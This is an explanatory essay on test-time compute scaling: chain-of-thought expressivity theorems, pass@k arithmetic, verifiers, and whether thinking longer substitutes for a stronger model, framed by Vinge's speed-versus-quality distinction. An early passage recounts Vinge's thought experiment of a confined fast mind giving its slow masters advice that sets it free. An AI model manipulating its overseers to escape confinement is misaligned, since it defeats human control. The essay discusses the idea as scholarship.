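# Test-time compute scaling as evidence on whether thinking longer substitutes for being smarter

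## Faster minds, better minds and what test-time compute measures

Test-time compute is the computation a trained AI model uses to answer a question, and training compute is the computation used to produce the model. For years, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used little test-time compute. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning at OpenAI, writes in *RL for LLMs* (2026), his slides for a Stanford course, that a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a penny, while training costs grew rapidly. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Other developers followed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, describes the scaling of test-time compute as widespread among them.

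Developers can therefore get better answers either by training a stronger model or by letting an existing one work longer on each question. Since 2024, many researchers have tried to measure how far the extra work makes up for a weaker model. Their results also bear on whether speed and quality of mind are interchangeable or separate dimensions of ability, a question Vernor Vinge raised in 1993, long before anyone could run an experiment on it.

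### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He distinguishes speed from quality almost in passing, while disputing the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler's proposal that people could confine such an intelligence and use its results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argues, the prisoner would surely think of advice for the masters that happened to set the prisoner free. At that ratio, three years for the prisoner last about a minute and a half for the masters.

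Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs fast. "Strong superhumanity", he writes, would be "more than cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent mind". He says it is hard to describe such a mind precisely, but he thinks the difference would be profound.

He supports that judgement with a thought experiment about a dog. If a dog's mind ran at very high speed, he asks, would a thousand years of dog life add up to any human insight? He gives no answer, but he plainly expects it to be no. He then adds in an aside that if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first, and only then ran it fast, "we might see something different". *Technological Singularity* (1993), a shorter version of the essay, keeps the dog but omits the aside. The aside matters because it allows for a mind that benefits from speed only after a change in how it works.

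The dog example is a loaded intuition, because a dog would spend a thousand years sleeping, eating and chasing things, not working on one problem. But Vinge applied a similar idea to people. Discussing immortality later in the essay, he says that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. On this view, any mind, including a human one, eventually runs out of uses for extra time unless it grows.

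Brown made a similar animal comparison three decades later. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, he says that a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years and get no better at it. He was explaining why reasoning models arrived when they did. In his opinion, GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have gained almost nothing from longer thinking, because a model needs a certain level of ability before longer thinking helps. This is a weaker claim than Vinge's, because a mind above Brown's threshold may gain a great deal from more time.

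Animals can also support the opposite view. Antikythera's *Generality*, an essay on intelligence in brains and machines, suggests that the main advantage of a big brain may be doing quickly and in parallel what would otherwise take step-by-step thought. If so, a small brain could reach some of the same results through slower, serial work, and the essay gives the Portia spider as an example of this kind of trade. Nobody has run the thousand-year experiment on a dog or a pigeon, but researchers can run something like it on language models.

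### How a language model spends computation

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a piece of text about a word long or shorter. For each token, the computer runs all the text so far through a fixed series of arithmetic operations that use the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) learned in training. This produces a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

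Training sets a model's parameters in stages. In pretraining, the model practises predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then adjust it further, and for reasoning models they mostly use reinforcement learning, which strengthens the ways of working that led to correct answers. Snell (2026) explains why pretraining dominated for so long in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, a Berkeley doctoral thesis. Errors in next-token prediction fall along a smooth power law as data, parameters and compute grow, and lower error improves performance on nearly every language task, so developers had a predictable recipe. But the recipe assumes unlimited data, and internet text is finite. Scores on the hardest mathematics and coding problems also rose too slowly with pretraining alone.

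A given model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token, so its test-time compute is roughly the number of tokens times the arithmetic per token. The arithmetic per token grows with the model's size, so a model with fourteen times the parameters needs about fourteen times as much. With equal compute, the smaller model can therefore write about fourteen tokens for each token from the larger one. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses this conversion to compare a small model given extra test-time compute with one about fourteen times its size.

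The most familiar way to use test-time compute is a longer chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers. Each step becomes part of the model's input for the next, so earlier results remain available. According to Brown's slides, accuracy and response length rose together during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model. Users can usually cap the length with a thinking budget, which vendors market as "reasoning effort". Snell and colleagues trained a model to use a similar method, revision, in which it writes a series of attempts at a problem, each with the earlier attempts in view.

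With repeated attempts, the model instead answers the same question many times from scratch, and random choices along the way lead to different solutions. The simplest way to pick one is a majority vote over the final answers. Brown's slides report that voting alone raised the score of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The alternative is a verifier, a program or second model that judges which attempts are right. Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct, which amounts to assuming a verifier that never errs.

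A verifier can also guide a search before a solution is complete. Snell and colleagues trained one to score each intermediate step. In beam search, the model proposes several candidates for the next step, the verifier ranks them, and the model continues from only the best few. This sort of search is among the oldest ideas in artificial intelligence. Snell's thesis traces it back to the chess computer Deep Blue and to AlphaGo, the 2016 Go program that surpassed human players only when its designers added search to the neural network's first guesses.

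Not every system fits one of these descriptions. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that repeats a block of its internal layers as many times as the user likes, so it computes for longer without writing more text. A token count would miss that extra work. Most systems, though, do their extra computing by generating more tokens, and nearly all the evidence comes from those systems.

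### Three things called speed

People call a mind or a machine fast for three different reasons. One of them, which Vinge calls clock speed, affects how soon an answer arrives but not how good it is. A model that writes 50 tokens a second and spends 10,000 tokens on a question answers in 200 seconds. On a chip ten times as fast, with the same random choices, it gives the same answer in 20 seconds. Vinge also mentions, as a far-fetched possibility, that engineers with weak hardware might still build a human equivalent if they accepted one that ran slowly.

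Suppose the model now writes 100,000 tokens in one chain. On the original chip this takes 2,000 seconds, and the answer may well change, because the model has ten times as many sequential steps and each can build on the ones before it. Ten copies of the model on ten machines could instead write 10,000 tokens each in parallel. They would produce the same total in only 200 seconds, but no copy would see another's work. This gives the model ten chances to start with a good approach, but less room to develop any one of them than it has in a single long chain.

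Chains of thought are serial, so waiting time eventually becomes the bottleneck as they get longer. Parallel attempts finish sooner but, in Brown's judgement, use compute less efficiently. However, *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that studies disagree on whether sequential refinement beats plain parallel sampling when both get the same compute.

Experiments on test-time compute vary the amount of thinking, so strictly they do not speed up a mind in Vinge's sense. Snell and colleagues, for example, measure compute in complete generated solutions and in arithmetic operations, and their scores would be the same on a slow chip as on a fast one. These studies still bear on Vinge's question, because a faster mind is useful only because it gets more thinking done per hour. A mind that runs a million times as fast does a million hours of thinking in one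 hour, and an experimenter can test how much those extra hours help by giving a model more time to think without changing its speed.

The match is imperfect, partly because thinking faster does not speed up the rest of the world. Brown points out on the Latent Space podcast that a model that thinks for three weeks takes at least three weeks to evaluate, and that a drug trial can go only as fast as the human body responds. These delays limit a fast mind in practice, but a benchmark of mathematics problems does not measure them.

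A language model also differs from Vinge's dog in memory. The dog presumably remembers some of its thousand years. A language model's parameters stay fixed while it answers, and Snell's thesis describes test-time computation as stateless, meaning that the model starts each question afresh and may repeat work it has just done for a related one. The experiments therefore measure the effect of thinking for a long time about one question and then forgetting it. A model that kept what it had worked out might gain more from the same amount of thinking.

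### What each view predicts

The two answers to Vinge's question lead to different predictions about a weaker and a stronger model. Let W(b) and S(b) be the weaker and stronger models' scores with a test-time budget of b. If speed and quality are interchangeable, then for any score S(b) there is some finite budget b′ at which W(b′) is at least as high. The ratio of b′ to b is how many times more thinking the weaker model needs, and it gives the exchange rate between test-time compute and training compute at equal performance. If speed and quality are distinct, each model has a ceiling that its score does not exceed however much test-time compute it receives, and the stronger model at some budget scores above the weaker model's ceiling.

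The view that thinking longer and being smarter are interchangeable rests on the universality argument that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. A commercial version of this argument appears in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, an edited conversation between Brown and the researcher Francois Chaubard. They agree that if intelligence were purely a function of test-time compute, a customer could buy arbitrary amounts of it. The conversation also includes a contrary observation, that a thousand queries to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, do not combine into anything substantially more intelligent than GPT-3.

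Chaubard uses sorting to argue against the idea that compute can substitute for intelligence. Suppose a model has seen only bubble sort, a slow method that orders a list by swapping neighbouring items, and nobody has yet discovered merge sort, which is far faster. Chaubard holds that no amount of test-time compute will lead the model to merge sort, since every example it has learned from is a bubble sort. Brown agrees if the model has no chance of finding merge sort. But if it has any chance at all, he replies, enough attempts will produce it, and a checker can easily see that the list was sorted much sooner. They disagree about whether the probability of the right answer is zero or merely very small. In practice, a small enough probability is as bad as zero, because the compute needed could be finite and still exceed what all the world's computers could provide.

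For intermediate cases, economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each raises the value of the other. The invented scores below show how a weaker and a stronger model would perform at four test-time budgets if training and test-time compute were substitutes, and if they were complements.

| Test-time budget | Substitutes: weaker model | Substitutes: stronger model | Complements: weaker model | Complements: stronger model |
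|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 24% | 60% |
| 100 | 60% | 75% | 26% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 85% | 26% | 88% |

The two worlds look identical at a budget of 1, where better training gives a 20-point advantage. In the world of substitutes, the weaker model always matches the stronger one when given ten times the budget, and the advantage of better training shrinks to 10 points at the largest budget. In the world of complements, the weaker model levels off at 26%, below the stronger model's starting score, and the advantage grows to 62 points as both models think longer.

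Thinking time and model ability can be complements even if the weaker model never stops improving with more thinking. The stronger model might simply gain more, so that the gap widens while the weaker one still reaches any given score, but later and with increasing amounts of compute. Benchmarks can also make the two look more like substitutes than they are. No score exceeds 100%, so a strong model that starts at 85% has little left to gain, and a weaker model may narrow the gap because the test has too few hard questions.

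Ceilings are also harder to establish than the definition suggests. An experiment stops at some budget, and a curve that stays flat up to a thousandfold increase might rise again later. The limit can also come from the method. Under majority voting, more attempts only identify the model's most common answer more reliably, which doesn't help if that answer is wrong. According to Brown's slides, the gains from voting flatten out at under 100 attempts. But *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), which checks many attempts with a verifier, reports that performance keeps improving well beyond the budget at which voting saturates. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) proves more generally that methods with access to a verifier or some other reward signal make better use of compute in the long run than methods without one.

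*T1* (2025), a study of whether small models can check answers themselves, observes that earlier successes with small models often relied on a large verifier. Those results are weaker evidence of what a small model can do alone, because the large verifier supplied some of the ability.

### Standing in for "smarter"

Researchers generally use one of three proxies for a better mind. Size is the most convenient, and Snell and colleagues use it, with a stronger model that has about fourteen times the parameters. Training compute is closer to the economic question because it is what a developer would save, but more of it can mean more parameters, more text or more reinforcement learning. Outsiders know neither number for most commercial models, so they use a later release instead. A newer model may have better data and training methods as well as more compute, so comparing releases doesn't show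 which of these caused an improvement.

None of these is a measure of intelligence. In the conversation with Chaubard, Brown says that he has no working definition of intelligence and prefers to look at many tests together. He is firmer that a single score per model no longer makes sense, because the score depends on how long the model thinks, and he wants scores plotted against compute, cost or time. On such a plot, the "smarter" model can be the one whose curve is higher at every budget, or the one whose curve keeps rising after the other has gone flat. The invented scores above include examples of both.

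Finally, a small language model is a poor stand-in for a dog because, unlike a dog, it has learned from a vast quantity of human writing, including the arguments, proofs and worked examples of people who did the thinking first. Brown regards this inheritance from human data as extremely important to what language models can do. Many small models have also learned from the outputs of larger ones, a practice called distillation, although Snell's thesis finds that broad imitation passes on style more readily than ability. If such a model matches a larger one by thinking longer, that is little evidence about what a thousand years would do for a dog. A firm ceiling, despite everything the model inherited, would be stronger evidence for Vinge's side of the argument than a match would be against it.

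Test-time compute scaling may be closer to Vinge's aside about a dog's mind that someone rewires before running it fast. Before giving an ordinary model more compute on the MATH problems, Snell and colleagues had to train it specifically to revise its answers, and train verifiers to judge them.

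## Theory: what more steps and more attempts can add

Without running any large model, theorists have worked out part of what extra test-time compute can do. They mostly treat longer chains of thought and repeated attempts separately because the mathematics differs. For longer chains, they mainly ask which problems a model could solve at all. For repeated attempts, they mainly ask how quickly the chance of getting at least one correct answer grows, and how much of that chance remains when the user has to pick one answer.

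### What one pass can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that send a text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from earlier positions (attention) and then does a small calculation of its own. All positions do this at the same time, so a layer can take in a long text at once. But a model with 40 layers has only 40 stages at which one result can build on another, however long the question is.

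A question might list many shuffles of five cups and ask where a ball ends up. A person would follow the ball one shuffle at a time. A model that answers in a single pass could instead combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 shuffles and twenty for a million. A long enough list therefore needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can perform. Some long problems don't have this difficulty. For example, a component that can count needs only one round to decide whether more than half of a million votes are "yes".

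Computer scientists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve if the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length. The circuits may include majority gates, which turn on when more than half of their inputs are on. Under standard conjectures, TC⁰ contains neither the shuffling problem nor the problem of deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way roads.

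Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from earlier proofs, some of them their own, that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. They then work out how much a chain of thought adds, depending on how its length grows with the input length n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
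|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with memory of about log n |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, including the shuffling problem |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in time that is a power of n (the class P) |

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of possible states and reads its input once from left to right, like a person who remembers only where the ball is now. The last two rows follow from a more general theorem about Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. With t tokens of thought, a transformer can do anything a Turing machine can do in t steps, but it cannot do anything that needs more memory than about t + log n.

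In the proof, the transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved along the tape. The chain of thought serves as the machine's memory. To read the tape at the current position, the transformer uses attention to find the most recent token that recorded a change there.

The theorem assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows slowly as the text gets longer. The constructions also need an idealised form of attention that excludes the current token, and a slightly more general version of a standard component that rescales each layer's inputs. The claim that a chain of length n adds power depends on the unproven conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. Merrill and Sabharwal also caution that they study what some setting of the parameters could compute, and training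 may never find that setting. The limits in the table are firmer because they hold for every setting, and so for every training method.

Real models store numbers in a fixed number of bits. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for that case. With no chain of thought, or with only about log n steps, a transformer of constant depth and constant precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class like TC⁰ but without majority gates. AC⁰ circuits cannot compute whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. With T steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided T grows no faster than a power of n. Each token computes one gate. Its position determines which gate comes next, attention fetches the gate's two inputs, and the model writes the result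 as the next token. The theorem allows a different transformer for every input length, so it does not show that one model works for all lengths.

Li and colleagues attribute the gain to depth. A result computed deep in the stack has few layers left above it, but once the model writes it down as a token, the whole stack can process it. They use this to explain an older experiment in which a model wrote only dots, as many as a worked solution would need, and did no better than when it answered directly. The dots used as much compute as reasoning would have, but carried no intermediate results forward. The number of tokens therefore measures how much test-time compute was used, but the benefit depends on what the tokens contain.

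They also trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks. One, adding numbers modulo 7, splits easily into parallel work, while theorists believe the other three are inherently serial. On the task of composing permutations of five items (the cup problem), accuracy without a chain of thought stayed at about 20%, the level of guessing among five options. A chain of thought can help simply by giving the model more information during training, so Li and colleagues ran a control that used the same intermediate results as training targets but did not have the model write them out step by step. On the serial tasks, models that wrote out the steps always did better, and the gap was widest for models with few layers.

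These theorems support the idea that thinking longer can replace at least one kind of size. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises Li and colleagues' result as showing that, without written steps, such serial problems would require proportionally many layers. A shallow model that writes its steps down can do what only a much deeper model could do in one pass. But the theorems compare models whose parameters were chosen for the task rather than learned. Two trained models of different quality may both be able in principle to perform every computation in P and still differ greatly in which ones they actually carry out.

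### One long chain or many short ones

Li and colleagues' proof that short chains add little also shows how much parallel work it takes to replace steps with attempts. If each token can take one of two values, a chain of T tokens has 2^T possible versions, and a wide enough circuit can try them all at once and keep the consistent one. Parallel work can replace the chain when T is the base-2 logarithm of the input length n, because there are only n versions to try. A chain of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰ versions, which is too many to try.

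*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar gap for models that vote. The model is given a graph, a set of points joined by lines, in two disconnected pieces, and must decide which of two target points lies in the same piece as a starting point. The theorem covers transformers of bounded depth and limited precision, and it assumes that TC⁰ does not contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory. Under these conditions, a single chain whose length is some power of n, the number of points, always solves the problem. A majority vote over independently sampled chains of constant length does hardly better than a coin toss, even if the number of chains grows as any fixed power of n. This is because a vote over that many short chains is itself a computation in TC⁰, so adding chains doesn't let the model solve problems outside that class.

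That result compares very short chains with a very long one. For intermediate lengths, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model in which each step of the chain can only look up the neighbours of one point. They first take a graph made of two separate paths of length L. An algorithm that makes L − 1 look-ups always finds the answer, while one that makes at most (L − 2)/2 is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing.

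Mirtaheri and colleagues then consider a chain of d junctions, each linked to the next by a short route of length l and a long one of length 2l. A model at a junction cannot see which route is shorter, so it has to guess. With a budget slightly above 2dl look-ups, one run almost always succeeds when d is large. With a budget slightly below 1.5dl, the success rate is barely above one half, even though the shortest path is dl long. Raising the success rate to two thirds by voting takes a number of runs that grows exponentially with d. Cutting the budget of a single chain by somewhat more than a quarter can therefore require exponentially many extra attempts. But the result holds only within the simplified model, and they say they have no proof that it applies to real transformers.

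Small transformers trained on similar graphs with five junctions showed the same pattern. Some learned to write the shortest path, some to write any path, and some to write out a full depth-first search, which follows one route until it fails and then backs up to try another. With one attempt each, the search model always produced a valid path, the any-path model did so 11% of the time, and the shortest-path model never did. The shortest-path model's success rate followed the chance of guessing right at every junction, which is 1 in 768 for this graph. At that rate, and with a perfect check on each path, it would need about 2,300 attempts to reach a 95% chance of success. Three open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters, tested on a smaller version of the problem, needed roughly a thousand tokens in a single chain to do better than chance, and extra chains helped only beyond that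 length.

Longer chains also failed to help the models that had learned only short ones. Their performance levelled off with larger budgets because their training had not covered what to do after a wrong turn. Some did recover by backtracking, and the researchers trained the any-path model further on its own successful answers, including those recoveries. On graphs with three junctions, four rounds of this raised its rate of valid paths from 21% to 92%, and its chains grew longer. In this experiment, training and longer thinking were complements, since a short course of training made longer thinking useful.

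The compute a chain uses eventually grows with the square of its length, because attention covers all earlier text, whereas the compute for separate attempts grows only in proportion to their number. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that once a chain is long enough for the problem, extra attempts use compute more efficiently than a longer chain. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several answers by the same model to the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, the answer with the shortest chain was correct more often than a randomly chosen one, by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on average, and the longest chains did worse than random ones. These results are compatible with the theorems, which concern the length a problem requires. A model may write an unusually long chain because it went wrong early and kept trying.

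### A patient person with scrap paper

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem covers every Turing machine, including a universal one, which reads a program from its tape and runs it. A single transformer with suitable parameters could therefore run any program in its prompt that finishes in polynomial time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about people, and then about dogs, long before transformers existed.

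Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, a message to an internet mailing list, asks whether a human or dog brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. He argues that anyone of normal intelligence can act as a universal Turing machine, given enough scrap paper, time and patience, because each step only requires following a simple rule. Since a Turing machine can also compute anything a finite superintelligence does, he concludes that a person who ran fast enough could be a superintelligence, "provided she run an appropriate program". He guesses that such a program might be short enough to memorise.

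His half-joking recipe for dogs is to train twenty poodles to respond to coloured lights by pressing with a paw, copy their brains into a computer and let them run along a virtual tape that carries the instructions. When a bored dog makes a mistake, the majority outvotes it. This works because each dog usually follows the rule and the dogs do not all lose interest at once.

Two members of the list objected within hours. Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, replied that Bostrom had assumed the hard part, which is creating the superintelligent program. Once it exists, an ordinary computer could run it far better than a pack of dogs. He added that the intelligence would belong to the simulated entity, and that the person or dog carrying out the steps would not become any smarter. Yudkowsky (1997), in his own *Re: Genius dogs*, agreed that intelligence is a property of the program, whoever executes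 it. He compared Bostrom's mistake to the philosopher John Searle's in the Chinese Room argument, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without understanding the language. On Yudkowsky's view, a faster brain is a superintelligence if intelligence means raw computing power, but not if it means what he called smartness.

Finney wanted to know what a person would achieve if he thought a million times faster but used only his own native reasoning. In an earlier debate on the list, he had argued that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long he thought. As a test, he had proposed giving an ordinary person hard problems from the high-IQ society Mensa and unlimited time. Experiments on thinking budgets in language models are close to that test and easier to run, because the experimenter can control what the model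 has access to.

Bostrom's argument establishes that a patient rule-follower can carry out any computable task with the right program and enough time and memory, but not how much time and memory would be enough. Suppose one second of a superintelligence's thought takes 10¹⁵ elementary operations. A person who performed one operation per second would need about 32 million years to reproduce it. Running the person faster on a computer could remove much of that delay, but the person would still need the program. If nobody supplied it, one could in principle try every program of a given length. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and checking a billion per second would take some 40 trillion years.

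Noam Brown relies on this kind of search when he replies to Chaubard that enough attempts will find merge sort if the chance of success is above zero. But a trained model does not guess at random, and the value of repeated attempts depends on how much better than random its guesses are.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each attempt. It then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

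pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Attempts | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 0% |
| 300 | 95% | 3% | 0% |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 0% |

A model that solves a problem with small probability p on each attempt needs about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of solving it. On a single problem, with a perfect verifier, a weaker model with p = 0.0001 therefore matches a stronger one with p = 0.01 if it makes about a hundred times as many attempts. This ratio, the stronger model's p divided by the weaker model's, is the same for every target success rate, so on one problem the two models are interchangeable unless the weaker model's p is 0.

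In theory p is almost never exactly zero. A language model assigns some positive probability to every possible token, so any text can appear unless the software cuts off the least likely tokens. But even if the model gives a 90% chance to every token of a particular 1,000-token solution, the probability of producing that exact text is only about 10⁻⁴⁶. Models can still solve problems because a great many different texts count as correct. If a model understands a subject so poorly that every correct text is this unlikely, p is zero for practical purposes.

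An experiment also cannot show that p, the chance of success on each attempt, is zero. Even 10,000 failures in a row would show only, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 0.0003.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of models on mathematics, formal proof and programming, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. It measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which asks for fixes to real software bugs, a much larger DeepSeek coding model went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best published single-attempt system scored 43% at the time.

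These gains are large, but much smaller than the formula predicts if every problem is equally hard. With p = 0.0002 on every programming problem, Gemma-2B should have solved 86% of them in 10,000 attempts. With p = 0.159 on every bug, the DeepSeek model should have fixed practically all of them within 250 attempts. The measured failure rates fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts, so each tenfold increase in attempts cut failures by about the same factor. This is much slower than the exponential decline that would occur if every problem had the same p.

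*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) explains the difference. In its tests, the failure rate on each individual problem did fall exponentially, as the formula requires. The power law appears only in the average, because the problems differ so much in difficulty. After k attempts, the model has solved most problems with p well above 1/k, and the remaining failures come mainly from problems with p below 1/k. The average failure rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If that share shrinks as a power of 1/k, so does the failure rate.

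If the share of problems with success probability below x is the square root of x, a single attempt fails on two thirds of the problems on average, 100 attempts fail on about 9% and 10,000 attempts fail on about 0.9%. Every hundredfold increase in attempts cuts failures by a factor of roughly ten. The chance of failing every attempt falls quickly for a typical problem, and the average falls slowly only because a few very hard problems always remain. If the success probability were exactly zero for, say, 5% of the problems, the curve would instead flatten at 95% coverage, though up to that point it could look much like the power law.

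The number of extra attempts a weaker model needs to match a stronger one therefore varies from question to question across a benchmark. The stronger model's p may be a hundred times higher on some questions and hardly higher at all on others. Giving the weaker model a hundred times as many attempts can close the gap on the first kind, but most of those attempts are wasted where the models are close, and they may be far too few where p differs by a factor of a million.

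### Picking the right attempt

Coverage counts a problem as solved if a correct answer is anywhere among the attempts. A programmer with a good test suite, or a mathematician whose software checks formal proofs, can find that answer. In most other cases a fallible verifier has to choose, and its errors limit how much extra attempts help.

Take a simple procedure in which the model keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer, and the user receives that answer. Let t be the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. On any attempt, the model produces a correct answer and the verifier accepts it with probability pt. It produces a wrong answer that slips through with probability (1 − p)f. Among accepted answers, the share that is correct is therefore

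accuracy = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, because more attempts make the verifier more likely to accept some answer but don't change the odds that the accepted answer is right. With p = 0.01, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, accuracy is about 15%. After 50 attempts the procedure has almost always returned an answer, so the score stays at about 15%, even though pass@k reaches 63% at 100 attempts and 95% at 300. A model with p = 0.1 and the same verifier gets 67%. More attempts would not close this gap on this problem, although both models' pass@k would eventually approach 100%.

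The odds that a single attempt by the weaker model is correct are 1 to 99. Acceptance by the verifier multiplies these odds by t/f, which is 18 here, giving 18 to 99. To reach 90% accuracy with the same t, the verifier would have to pass only about one wrong answer in a thousand. For p = 0.0001, it would have to pass only about one in 100,000. A weak model therefore needs a more precise verifier than a strong one to get the same benefit from extra attempts, because its correct answers are rarer.

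Extra test-time compute can also go into checking. If the verifier checked each answer twice and its errors were independent, passing both checks would multiply an answer's odds of being correct by 18 twice, and accuracy would rise to 77%. A third check would raise it to 98%. This is one reason why methods that check many attempts can keep improving after voting has stopped helping. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a verifier that misses a subtle error once may well miss it again.

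The calculation treats the verifier's judgement as a yes or no. If the verifier instead assigns scores and the user takes the highest-scoring answer, more attempts can do harm, because each one may produce a wrong answer that the verifier scores above all the right ones. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse this case in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The system learns a linear relation from noisy examples, draws k candidate predictions for a new input and prefers those that a judge scores highly. The judge scores each prediction by how close it is to the judge's own answer, which may differ from the true one.

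When the judge is close enough to the truth, the error falls steadily as k grows. When it is far off, the error falls to a minimum at some finite number of samples and then rises. Halder and Pehlevan found a similar minimum with real language models when Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answered grade-school mathematics questions many times and a second small model, with a simple prompt, scored the answers. With a stronger judge that checked each step of the reasoning, the error fell almost steadily, along a power law. Halder and Pehlevan describe the agreement with their theory as qualitative.

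### How training changes the return on attempts

The formulas so far treat a model's ability as fixed. Developers also need to know whether training makes extra attempts more or less valuable, to decide whether the next unit of compute should go to training or to more attempts.

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) models fine-tuning in which training adjusts only a network's last layer. Some problems in the model are intrinsically more variable than others, and an attempt succeeds if it lands close enough to a target. Assuming a perfect verifier, Levi shows that the failure rate after k attempts falls as a power of k, as in the experiments. The exponent, which sets how steeply failures fall, is the smaller of two numbers. One, β, depends only on how many very hard problems the task contains. The other grows as the network's average error shrinks, so it increases with training.

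An undertrained model therefore has a shallow curve, because its errors make even moderately difficult problems look nearly impossible. Training makes the curve steeper until its slope reaches β. After that, more training still lowers the failure rate but no longer changes the slope. In Levi's terms, a developer should train until the slope is close to its limit and then use further compute for more attempts.

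How many extra attempts make up for weaker training differs between the two phases. If two models have equal failure rates on the first attempt, but failures fall with exponent 0.5 for the better-trained model and 0.25 for the other, the weaker model needs 100 attempts to match 10 of the stronger one's, and 10,000 to match 100. The stronger model's relative advantage grows as both make more attempts, as it would if training and attempts were complements, though neither model reaches a ceiling. Once both exponents have reached β, the weaker model can match any score with a fixed multiple of the stronger model's attempts, so attempts act as a substitute for training.

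Levi checked the prediction in two small experiments. In the first, he trained the last layer of an image classifier on pictures whose correct label people disagree about. In the second, a small language model learned mathematics from a larger model's worked solutions, using between 10 and 6,309 examples. In both, the curve steepened with more training data and then stopped steepening. Levi acknowledges that this is modest evidence about large language models. He notes that a stronger model may effectively make the task simpler, in which case β would also rise and training would have no fixed limit to reach.

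Halder and Pehlevan's model allows a more direct comparison of the two kinds of spending. If the judge knows the truth and always picks the best of k samples, the error at large k is approximately

(πs²/k²) × exp(Δ²/s²),

where s is the spread of the model's predictions and Δ is the distance between its average prediction and the truth. Doubling the samples cuts the error to a quarter, whatever the amount of training. A poorly trained model pays through the exponential term. To match a model with the same spread and no systematic error, it needs exp(Δ²/2s²) times as many samples. That is a factor of about 1.6 if its average prediction is one spread away from the truth, 90 if it is three away, and some 270,000 if it is five away. The models remain interchangeable in principle, but the price rises so fast with systematic error that a few more units of Δ put the match out of reach.

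In this model, extra samples help more than extra training data when the judge is accurate, the system already has plenty of data for each quantity it has to learn, and its starting assumptions don't restrict it much. Halder and Pehlevan represent difficulty as noise in the task, and the advantage of extra samples shrinks as that noise increases. They also show that extra training data can help more than extra samples when the system gives little weight to the judge's scores.

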